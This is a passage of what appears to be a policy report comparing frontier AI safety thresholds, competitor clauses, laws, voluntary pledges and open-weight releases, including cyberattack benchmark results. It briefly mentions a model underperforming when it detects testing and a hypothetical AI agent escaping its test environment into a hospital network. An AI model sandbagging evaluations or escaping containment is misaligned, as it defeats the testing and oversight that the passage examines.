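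The $1 billion reference point is a bigger problem. The paper's total adds up many small crimes over a year, whereas the legal figure applies to one incident. The paper acknowledges the mismatch and treats $1 billion only as an order of magnitude. But $1 billion is just 0.2 per cent of the paper's baseline, so almost any popular tool that made fraud slightly easier would exceed that amount. A regulator could use the method to compare models or ways of releasing them, but could not use the $1 billion threshold to separate a catastrophic model from an ordinary one.

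### The proposed common floor

Anterola and colleagues propose a cybersecurity floor that does not depend on the dollar estimate. A model would trigger stronger safeguards once it completed the full TLO attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. Everyone would use the same test software, a number of attempts fixed in advance and a budget of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). The budget is fixed because models get further when they can work for longer. In one study, raising it from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent.

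Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have triggered this floor. Anterola and colleagues chose a yes-or-no rule because it is harder to dispute than a particular percentage. The rule would also prevent a developer from evading a commitment by choosing a private test that its own model passes.

The rule has a statistical weakness. Anterola and colleagues apply it to the lower end of a confidence interval, the range of success rates that fit the results, so that one lucky attempt does not decide the outcome. But with the method they specify, the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once, so the refinement changes nothing. This may not matter much, because even a lucky success proves that the model can complete the attack. It matters more that the rule can miss a dangerous model. A model that succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts would fail all of ten attempts about 60 per cent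 of the time, and the floor would then not apply. With 60 attempts, the chance of missing it would fall to about 5 per cent.

If every developer relied on TLO alone, they would all clear a model that attacked this network poorly but could attack a hospital's well. Anterola and colleagues also want a separate measure of how well models find and exploit flaws in real software. They say outsiders can verify their floor today but cannot yet enforce it, because no authority has the power to audit developers against it.

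For automated AI research, they propose a different kind of floor, which a model meets if it makes AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. They derived it by looking for a condition that fits the wording of all three companies' thresholds. It is close to OpenAI's Critical threshold, which takes more advanced abilities to trigger than Anthropic's does. A floor built this way starts from what the least demanding company has already accepted. It also comes late, because by the time anyone could confirm that a model had met the condition, the field would have made 15 months of ordinary progress in three.

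### Why biological risk has no number

The companies' wording agrees most closely on biological weapons. At the lower threshold, all three describe a model that gives significant help with a weapon to people with limited skills or resources. Anthropic refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, OpenAI to novices, and Google DeepMind to actors with low to medium resources. Even so, Anterola and colleagues could not derive a common minimum standard from this agreement.

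Cybercrime is common, so researchers can check each term of the formula against police reports, surveys and simulated attacks. They lack the evidence to do the same for sophisticated biological attacks, which have been so rare in modern times that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed a success rate, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate what an imaginary group might achieve, but they have no record to check their estimates against.

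Existing tests cover only part of what an attacker would have to do. An attack requires completing a series of stages, and the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage. AI models already do very well on tests of written knowledge, which matters most at the planning stage. Later stages depend more on materials and practical laboratory skill, which few tests measure. In Anthropic's trials with experts, Claude Opus 4 raised the quality of written plans by a factor of 1.82, and Claude Opus 4.5 raised it by 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, so these differences may be noise, and a model may also underperform if it detects that it is being tested.

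Anterola and colleagues describe a floor that could be set once better evidence exists. It would apply when a model was estimated to multiply the overall chance of success by a set amount, such as two, even after allowing for uncertainty. They argue that the improvement would have to come from the practical stages, because more help with planning barely changes the overall chance while the practical obstacles remain. That is true of the absolute chance but not of the ratio. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of planning correctly and a one in 1,000 chance of doing the rest, perfect planning doubles the overall chance, from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000. This would be a large change under a floor defined by a ratio, but might not be under one defined by expected deaths.

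Three companies can evidently adopt similar wording without agreeing on, or even knowing, when it would require them to act. Anthropic has written that it cannot judge with confidence whether a model has crossed its lower biological threshold, because the threshold is too vague. Its higher threshold concerns weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. Anthropic has conceded that many models already give "significant help" in the literal sense, but it thinks that reading misses the danger it had in mind, and it expects to revise the text.

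### Competitor clauses

Some frameworks also include a competitor clause, in which the developer reserves the right to relax its safeguards, or to judge its own risk, based on what its rivals have done.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a marginal-risk provision. If OpenAI confirms that another developer has released a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that domain. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

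The marginal-risk provision fits poorly with OpenAI's thresholds because the two use different baselines. To decide whether a model gives novices meaningful help with a biological weapon, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind similarly compares its models with a world without generative AI. Neither baseline changes when other companies release dangerous models. Under the marginal-risk provision, the baseline includes whatever rivals have released. A rival's release can therefore change what OpenAI has to do about a model without changing how OpenAI classifies it.

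Anthropic's clause concerns its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that version 3.0 of the policy ended this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If every developer adopted that condition, at most one would have to pause at any time, because only one can be well ahead of all the others. None would have to pause in a close race, which is where the formal models generally predict the least caution.

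The companies' reasons are serious. Anthropic calls safety a collective action problem, in which the overall risk depends on what many developers do. Google DeepMind likewise says that its measures will protect society only if other organisations provide similar protection. If a dangerous ability is already freely available, one company's restrictions stop few attackers and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. A careful developer that stops alone may also let a careless one take the lead. There is some support for this in Gan's finding that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common limit.

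A conditional promise can encourage restraint, as the threat of a renewed race does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But that model assumes a limit that both firms can see. Real developers use different thresholds and often test in private, so a company could invoke the condition over a breach that its rival denies, or that never happened.

Stelling and colleagues object that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry's standards fall over time. OpenAI's condition that a change must not meaningfully increase overall risk does not fully answer this, because many small increases can add up. Suppose developers take turns relaxing their safeguards, and each change adds 5 per cent to the existing risk, which the developer making it considers too little to matter. Each new level becomes the starting point for the next decision, so after 15 changes the risk has doubled without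 any developer breaking a rule.

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival limits the damage, but only relative to that rival. A company with such a clause can weaken its safeguards until they are just stronger than those of the least careful developer with a comparable model. If that developer weakens its safeguards further, or a new one arrives with weaker safeguards, the others may follow. OpenAI also has to judge for itself whether its safeguards are better, and it may overrate them, as developers can in Tan's model.

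A common minimum standard would limit how far companies can weaken their safeguards to match competitors, without forbidding competitor clauses altogether. Anterola and colleagues similarly argue that when one company adopts a weaker or unverifiable trigger, the others come under pressure to match it, and that a minimum outsiders can check reduces this pressure.

BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* describes a September 2026 proposal in which OpenAI called for international standards, partly to solve collective action problems. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, a Greek news report from December 2026, describes a more specific plan. Developers would have to prove their safeguards adequate each time a model was about to pass an agreed level of capability, so that companies that took more precautions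 would not fall behind. OpenAI cited its own recent pause, which it had to decide on without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

The plan does not settle who would enforce the levels, and it may lack a good way to measure them. OpenAI favours using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own figures, but outsiders cannot check them because they come from internal code.

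## Laws, state programmes and joint pledges compared

OpenAI's plan for agreed levels of capability needs someone to set the levels and enforce them. Governments could do both, and several have passed laws on frontier AI. But the laws of the EU, California and New York leave each developer to decide how dangerous a model must be before work on it stops. Companies and governments have also made joint pledges, which have little legal force.

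### What the laws and state programmes require

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that the major powers are starting to agree about the worst dangers of AI even while they fight over chips and trade. It draws on a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, which wants a global compact on extreme AI risks, so it focuses more on similarities than differences. It still describes the newer rules in enough detail to compare them on the four parts of a doctrine.

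| Instrument | Risks that count | What triggers a duty | Required action | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Systemic risks in the Act's legal sense | A model among the most capable, presumed above 10^25 operations | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | The provider, by criteria it must justify |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, including $1 billion in damage from one incident | A critical safety incident, such as a theft of weights that leads to death or injury | Report the incident | The developer |
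| New York's RAISE Act | Serious safety incidents | An incident | Notify within about 72 hours | The developer |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Mainly cybersecurity | A covered frontier model approaches release | None; developers may give the government up to 30 days' access | The developer |
| China's TC260 framework | Risks from advanced systems | Training compute near 10^26 operations | Closer scrutiny, rapid reporting of serious incidents | Depends on China's other rules |
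| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia framework | Extreme risks | A planned release | Test for dangerous capabilities first | Whoever adopts the framework |

Many of these measures do not bind developers. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and California's reporting duty is in force, but New York's Act does not take effect until January 2027. The June order instructs federal agencies to design an access scheme that is voluntary for developers, and it rejects compulsory licensing.

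TC260 is China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, and a standard does not by itself have the force of law. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) describes China's other AI rules as targeted at particular uses, such as generative AI services, the labelling of AI-generated content and chatbots that imitate people. The Shanghai framework comes from a research laboratory and a safety organisation, which cannot impose tests on Chinese companies, although GCSP writes that the framework "requires" tests before release.

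The theft of a model's weights shows how the rules overlap. Suppose that in 2027 someone steals the weights of a model whose developer operates in California, New York and the EU and has signed the EU code, and that people are injured as a result. The developer must report the theft in California, where the duty covers stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. It must also notify New York within about three days and normally inform European authorities within five. The federal order adds no reporting duty because it concerns access before release. A rival with the same weakness would still depend on one of the three authorities to pass on the warning.

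### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere, made a joint pledge at a summit in Seoul. *AI safety institutes form network* (Hemmadi, 2024) reports that they agreed to test frontier models, to set thresholds at which the risks became "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce those risks. Eleven governments separately agreed that their new safety agencies would share information and research. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh note that an industry alliance in China organised its own safety commitment for Chinese companies.

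The Seoul promise came close to a doctrine because it had a trigger and a required action. But each company chose its own thresholds, and there was no penalty for breaking the promise. Some companies never published the framework they had promised. Anthropic has since made its own pledge to pause depend on its lead over competitors, although the Seoul promise, as Hemmadi reported it, made no exception for a developer in a close race.

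### The White House Accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft, Mistral AI and the Chinese developers did not sign. The Accord is voluntary, and Gan's model predicts that it will not slow the race.

At a meeting on 3 December, the companies and the Trump administration agreed on the first deadlines. CNA (2026) relays a White House statement that gives these dates:

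- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team, hires an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announces how it will introduce internal controls. The controls must monitor models' alignment in critical areas and keep models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum internal standards for these controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

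The deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has acted, but they do not make the companies' standards comparable, because each company writes its own and chooses and pays its own auditor. One company could stop a training run after any unauthorised internet connection while another only recorded the connection, and both could meet the January deadline.

Nvidia and Anthropic could sign the same pledge despite their leaders' different views of AI risk, because it called for controls without settling which dangers justified them. Two weeks before the signing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that predictions of AI destroying humanity were irresponsible and "not grounded on science". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for slower development because of the risks.

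### The Paris call

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, gathered about fifty participants in Paris and by video on 9 November 2026. The meeting produced the Paris call for AI safety and security. Press reports give different numbers of company signatories. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), a Turkish news report, relays a list from the office of Canada's prime minister:

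- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
- **Civil-society organisations:** AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

The Canadian technology site BetaKit also counts six states and ten companies. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which reports on the French presidency's communiqué, says that executives from seven companies took part. That number appears to refer to attendance, so ten is the better figure for companies that signed.

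The leaders of the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone took part, as did the US Treasury secretary, but none of their countries is on the list of signatories. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Macron nevertheless wrote, in a social media post reproduced in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), that he had obtained commitments "from everyone". *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, adds that no official EU representative took part, although the EU has the most developed law on the subject. The call remains open to new signatories.

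Signatory developers promised to publish their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, build ways to shut them down, and strengthen internal oversight. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. The signatories also plan a common method of evaluation, a public repository of non-sensitive results, and better early warning of serious incidents.

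These duties go further than those of the Accord, because they include publication and outside access. But the Accord has deadlines, while the Paris communiqué gave no timetable and no sanctions, according to Libnanews (2026). Accounts of the call also do not describe an agreed level of danger at which a developer must use its shutdown mechanism. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, people's promises became much less reliable when nobody knew exactly where the danger began, so a duty to build a shutdown mechanism may achieve little without an agreement on when to use it.

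### A standards body run by developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to found a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). They are basing it on the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its enforcement powers are still undefined.

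In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that an American organisation funded mostly by industry should test the most powerful systems before release. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but that version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

Such a body could set the common standard for audits and reports that the Accord lacks, but it would depend on funding from the companies it judged. If it approved one set of tests for all three founders, a flaw in those tests could become a common-cause failure at three leading developers. The founders could reduce this danger by requiring at least two separately designed tests for each severe risk.

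Smaller developers have a different objection. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accusing the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs rules but disputes who should write them. Cohere later signed the Paris call, which fits his position because governments and civil-society groups signed it too.

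### Embedded evaluators and the US–China talks

Amodei called for slower development on 12 September 2026 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the call, as did Elon Musk and Hassabis. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes".

The essay's most concrete result was Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer and can see what it is building. OpenAI promised to do the same. Musk and Hassabis endorsed a slowdown, but that does not oblige SpaceX or Google to admit evaluators. Such access makes mutual restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised would do so only if evaluators could examine unreleased models, since rivals can already examine released ones, and could tell the other developer or the public what they found.

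The US and Chinese governments have made less specific commitments. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Talks could lead to common rules, but they do not require either country to test or withhold a model.

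| Pledge | Participants | Main duties | Outside check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | 16 companies | Test models, set thresholds, stop if risks cannot be reduced | None specified | None |
| White House Accord | 6 companies | Internal controls, board review | Auditor hired by each company | None |
| Paris call | 6 states, 10 companies, 4 civil-society groups | Disclosure, shutdown mechanisms, early warning | Independent experts | None announced |
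| Standards Authority (planned) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Common standards for tests and incident reports | Certified auditors | Undefined |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, OpenAI | Admit outsiders | The evaluators | None announced |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Talks | None announced | None announced |

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies in all three initiatives (the Accord, the Paris call and the plan for a standards authority). If all the promises were kept, they would face the most outside scrutiny, while developers that signed nothing would face no more than before.

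### Whether the rules are converging on a common floor

GCSP identifies four dangers that recur in official documents from very different political systems: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control over autonomous systems. It also sees agreement on three methods: using a compute threshold to identify the most powerful models, testing before release, and promptly reporting serious incidents.

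The Paris call supports much of this. Its planned evaluations cover cybersecurity, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical dangers. But accounts of the call do not mention manipulation among these priorities, and OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. GCSP's heading for its list, "The four risks nobody disputes", therefore overstates the agreement. The evidence for agreement is strongest on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control.

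Overlapping laws can also create a common minimum standard in practice without a treaty. A developer that must notify New York of an incident within 72 hours has to detect and classify it in that time, and can then send the same facts to European authorities before their five-day deadline with little extra work. Its internal procedures everywhere then follow the stricter deadline. Something similar may have happened when OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet California and EU law, and included types of harm that its older framework left out.

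Jurisdictions agree less on compute thresholds than they appear to. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, combines a reference point of about 10^26 operations with a model's capability and effect on society. TC260 and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress use similar figures. The EU presumes systemic risk starting at 10^25 operations, so the presumption would cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25, about half the Korean reference point.

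The Strategic Foresight Group proposes an international band from 10^26 to 10^27 operations. If governments adopted the upper end as their common threshold, it would be a hundred times the EU's. That would not weaken EU law if the EU kept its own threshold, but other countries could cite the common one as a reason not to regulate models below it.

Training compute can also be a poor measure of danger. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh observe that developers have made models much better at complex problems by training them further and by using more computing power when they run. Two models on opposite sides of a compute threshold could be equally useful to an attacker. The threshold mainly identifies which models to examine and does not establish when a developer should withhold one.

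Some of the remaining disagreement may be superficial. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion among officials and experts organised by the Forum for Cooperation on AI. Participants thought that jurisdictions differed mostly in language and infrastructure, not in underlying goals. They suggested mapping frameworks to one another so that a company could see when compliance with one largely satisfied another. The summary does not identify speakers, so readers cannot judge how far their opinions reflected their governments' positions.

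The definition of an incident can also affect which events are reported. Suppose an AI agent escapes from its test environment, reaches a hospital's network and stops before it does any damage. A rule that includes near misses would require a report, but one that defines an incident by harm might not. Two countries could therefore both require prompt reporting and still receive reports about different events. Participants in the discussion wanted common definitions that distinguish near misses from failures.

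Tanner and colleagues also report a reason to keep some differences between jurisdictions. Harmonisation can drift towards the lowest standard that all parties will accept, so participants wanted jurisdictions to be free to set higher standards and share evidence about what works. Singapore, for example, matches companies with independent testers who examine particular problems, such as discrimination in hiring. Demand was strong enough that Singapore added a scheme to accredit testers. This is learning by experiment, although it concerns frequent faults rather than catastrophes.

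The evidence for convergence is therefore stronger on testing and reporting than on stopping. Even testing and reporting do not yet form a common floor, which would have to bind every actor. The American test scheme is voluntary, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

### How many countries have arrangements for sharing incidents

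Reports about incidents reduce systemic risk only if they reach others who are exposed. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led a study for the World Internet Conference, published in November 2026, that examined whether 24 countries were prepared to govern frontier AI. Researchers looked for public evidence on 22 indicators and graded each country on each one, from D up to A and then S. The study calls the top two grades "relatively stable arrangements".

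| Indicator | Countries with A or S | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 | 67% |
| Taking part in international mechanisms | 14 | 58% |
| Cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises | 7 | 29% |
| Incident reporting and near-miss sharing | 6 | 25% |
| Risk mitigation and control over deployment | 5 | 21% |

Both figures for incidents are below 30 per cent, but neither is a direct count of countries that share incident reports. A country earns an A for incident reporting if it has an official channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to report them, and a published record of an incident that its authorities received or handled since 2024. Only the top grade requires the country to share the information. The legal duty does not have to cover near misses.

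To get an A for cross-border cooperation, a country needs to have taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario, and to have either an agreement to share risk information or a joint warning or guidance document. A country that joined one exercise and signed one joint guidance document could get an A without agreeing to share reports. A country that exchanges reports under a formal agreement but has joined no exercise would get a B.

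The method may overlook confidential channels, and it marks down countries that have not had a suitable incident to handle. It may also score some countries too high, because the researchers could count the rules of a single state or province, and they credited France, Germany and Italy with EU law. The data on laws and institutions stop at 31 August 2026, before the Accord and the Paris call. The study covers so few countries that one more A would have raised the cross-border share from 29 to 33 per cent. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn against extending the results to other countries.

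Comparing the indicators is more informative than looking at the 30 per cent line. Twice as many countries reached the top two grades for taking part in international mechanisms as for cross-border notification and exercises. Only five countries earned an A or S for control over deployment, and all five had also suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. Governments have apparently found it easier to join networks and write standards than to build emergency procedures. For systemic risk, though, which countries are involved matters more than the percentage. A reliable channel between the United States and China would connect more frontier developers than channels between many of the other countries in the sample.

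### Whether developers can choose the weakest regime

The Carnegie Endowment's idea of forum shopping suggests that developers faced with different rules will look for the least demanding ones. They could move their work, avoid strict markets, or sign only undemanding pledges.

There is some evidence of the last of these. Google and Meta signed the White House Accord but not the Paris call, which demands more disclosure and outside evaluation. The planned standards authority is also proceeding without the federal oversight that its founders first wanted. On 22 September 2026, according to Stan, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. Seven weeks later, only six states signed the Paris call, so most governments, like some developers, remained outside it.

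These choices may have other explanations. An American company has political reasons to sign an agreement promoted by its own president, and the Accord is stricter than the Paris call in one respect, its deadlines. The founders of the standards authority lost federal oversight because officials could not agree on it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both pledges, although nothing obliged them to accept the more demanding terms of either.

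A law is harder to escape than a pledge. The EU's rules cover providers that put a model on the EU market, so a company in California or Shanghai can avoid them only by giving up European customers. A developer will do that only if the rules cost it more than the market is worth, which is unlikely for a requirement to write a safety plan but conceivable for a long ban on a profitable model. Neither GCSP nor Tanner and colleagues give an example of a frontier developer that moved to avoid AI rules, but most of these rules are new, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that no developer will move.

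Differences between rules can favour the largest developers. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise argued that reconciling overlapping duties is hardest for smaller organisations and public bodies. A frontier developer can pay lawyers to help it comply with every regime, while a small company may have to leave a market or spend money on paperwork instead of safety. A common minimum standard could reduce this burden if compliance in one jurisdiction counted in the others.

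Market access gives governments little leverage over a developer that earns nothing from their markets. This matters most for weakest-link harms, which a single careless release can cause. The Paris call has no Chinese signatories, and people in all six signatory states can download a model that a developer elsewhere posts online.

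## Open-weight releases and other developers' restraint

Open release is the hardest case when actors set their rules separately, because nobody can undo it and one developer's release limits what everyone else's caution can achieve. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which the developer most optimistic about release decides the outcome for all. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) points out that the developer permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users and repair weak safeguards, and that users can remove the built-in safeguards.

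In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because the model might significantly help people with basic training to make biological or chemical weapons. Six days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek posted the weights of an updated version of its R1 model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that R1 outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. These benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4. If it was equally dangerous, Anthropic's protections lost most of their value within a week.

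### How much time restraint buys

The delay is usually longer. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Under a stricter test, which requires the open model to score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch adds that both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers do not always release their best models.

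UK AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyberattack skills. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On TLO, the 32-step simulated network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed by five months on the narrow tasks. On TLO, it did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not among the best at cyberattacks even then, so its lag on that test exceeds UK AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months.

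The lag in 2025 had been 6 to 10 months, so open models were catching up in this field, although Epoch's estimate of the general lag had grown slightly from an earlier three months. UK AISI regards its evidence from simulated networks as weaker because it used only a few networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models. It warned that the results did not predict whether open models would match the large advances of April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 became the first models to complete TLO.

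In July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which completed TLO once in ten attempts. Moonshot posted the model's weights 111 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so this ability took less than four months to become freely available. A single result is a noisy measure of that delay, though. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models?* warns that the first model to cross a threshold has often been lucky.

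Open models' lag in time also differs from their capability gap with the best closed models. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model 3.4 months older, while the best closed model scored 60. The lag measures how long defenders have to prepare. The capability gap matters after an open release, because defenders with access to the best closed models may still have better tools than the attackers.

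If the lag is four months, a company that restricts a dangerous model for a year protects the public mainly during the first four months. But restraint may also lengthen the lag if followers depend on distillation, which means training their own models on a leader's outputs, because a leader that withholds its model deprives them of that material. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* discusses an American allegation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models, though nobody has established this publicly.

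### What open-weight developers publish about testing

Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when an advanced model is safe to post online. Their two accounts describe very different practices in 2025:

| Developer | What it published about dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (gpt-oss) | Tests of a version that it had deliberately trained for malicious tasks |
| Meta (Llama 4) | No assessment against its own safety framework |
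| Mistral AI | A method for moderating inputs, but no capability tests |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | No evaluations comparable to OpenAI's for similar models released weeks later |

OpenAI's method suits an open release because it tests what a hostile user could turn the model into, as well as the safeguarded version that the company releases. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards soon appeared online, so the precaution was realistic.

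OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. This conclusion had some support, since the month before, Alibaba had released a model that scored higher on Epoch's general index. But the reasoning resembles a competitor clause and can loosen standards in the same way. A rival can also strengthen weak safeguards later, whereas an open model remains available as it was released.

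Zhipu AI made GLM-5.2, the open-weight model most capable of carrying out attacks in June 2026. Zhipu was one of the companies in METR's index that had not published the framework they promised at Seoul. That promise therefore did little to govern the open model for which it mattered most.

### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot made K3 available on its own service on 16 July 2026 and announced that it would post the weights by 27 July. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the hosted model and published their results on 23 July. The UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment found K3 well behind the best closed models but ahead of GLM-5.2:

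| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on 41 real flaws in browser software | 24% | 32% | Higher |
| Flaws through which the model could run any code it chose | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through TLO's 32 steps | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks. The agencies had switched off the closed models' safeguards for the comparison, but those safeguards are on when the public uses the models. Four publicly released closed models had already completed TLO, so the ability was not new, but K3 made a weaker version of it available without supervision.

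One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. An attacker with the weights can also keep trying. At a success rate of 10 per cent, 22 independent attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. UK AISI estimated that an attempt of the same length cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so 22 attempts at that price would cost about $1,000. Real networks are harder targets than TLO, which has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

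Moonshot posted the weights on 27 July, four days after the assessment appeared, under what TechInformed describes as a custom licence. But licences offer little protection against misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's open models for military purposes that the licence prohibited.

K3's single completion of TLO would have triggered the cybersecurity floor that Anterola and colleagues proposed that same month. A closed developer could provide the stronger safeguards by vetting customers and monitoring their use of the model. Moonshot had no comparable option after posting the weights, so for an open-weight developer the rule would in practice have meant not releasing the model.

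### A multiplier for release conditions

Anterola and colleagues account for this difference with a multiplier on expected harm, set at 1 for a model that any customer can use over the internet. The multiplier combines how many attackers get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can work and how often they escape detection, plus an allowance for leaks. It is 2 for open weights. For a model available only to vetted customers, it ranges from 0.001 for unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass the checks, to 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

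Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in harm with public access, $135.8 billion with open weights and $0.32 billion with access limited to vetted customers. These figures are purely illustrative, because they chose the multipliers for each type of access without citing evidence. Suppose four developers with such models admit only vetted customers and a fifth posts its weights. Attackers would use the fifth model, so by these estimates the expected harm would be about $136 billion a year, even if the other four remained careful.

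On these assumptions, public access causes about 200 times as much harm per year as access limited to vetted customers, and open weights cause only twice as much as public access. But these multipliers don't account for how long the harm lasts. If a company sells a dangerous model to anyone who pays and withdraws it after three months, it causes a quarter of a year's harm. Open weights that remained equally useful to attackers for two years would cause 16 times as much in total.

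### The case for open release

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that powerful models should be open by default and restricted only when there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Those measures need not involve the model. For example, banks can block suspicious payments, software companies can fix flaws, and suppliers of synthetic DNA can check their customers.

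The commentary argues that auditors and regulators can examine an open model for hidden faults without relying on the developer's account. It adds that hospitals and public agencies can adapt the model to local needs and run it on their own computers, where privacy does not depend on a company's promise. People had already shared about 160,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. UK AISI adds that a provider cannot change or discontinue an open model that others rely on, and that some of AISI's own safety research requires access to weights.

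Power is the larger concern. Workers, small businesses and governments will have to rent essential technology on a few companies' terms if those companies control the best models. AI Frontiers calls this arrangement "digital feudalism".

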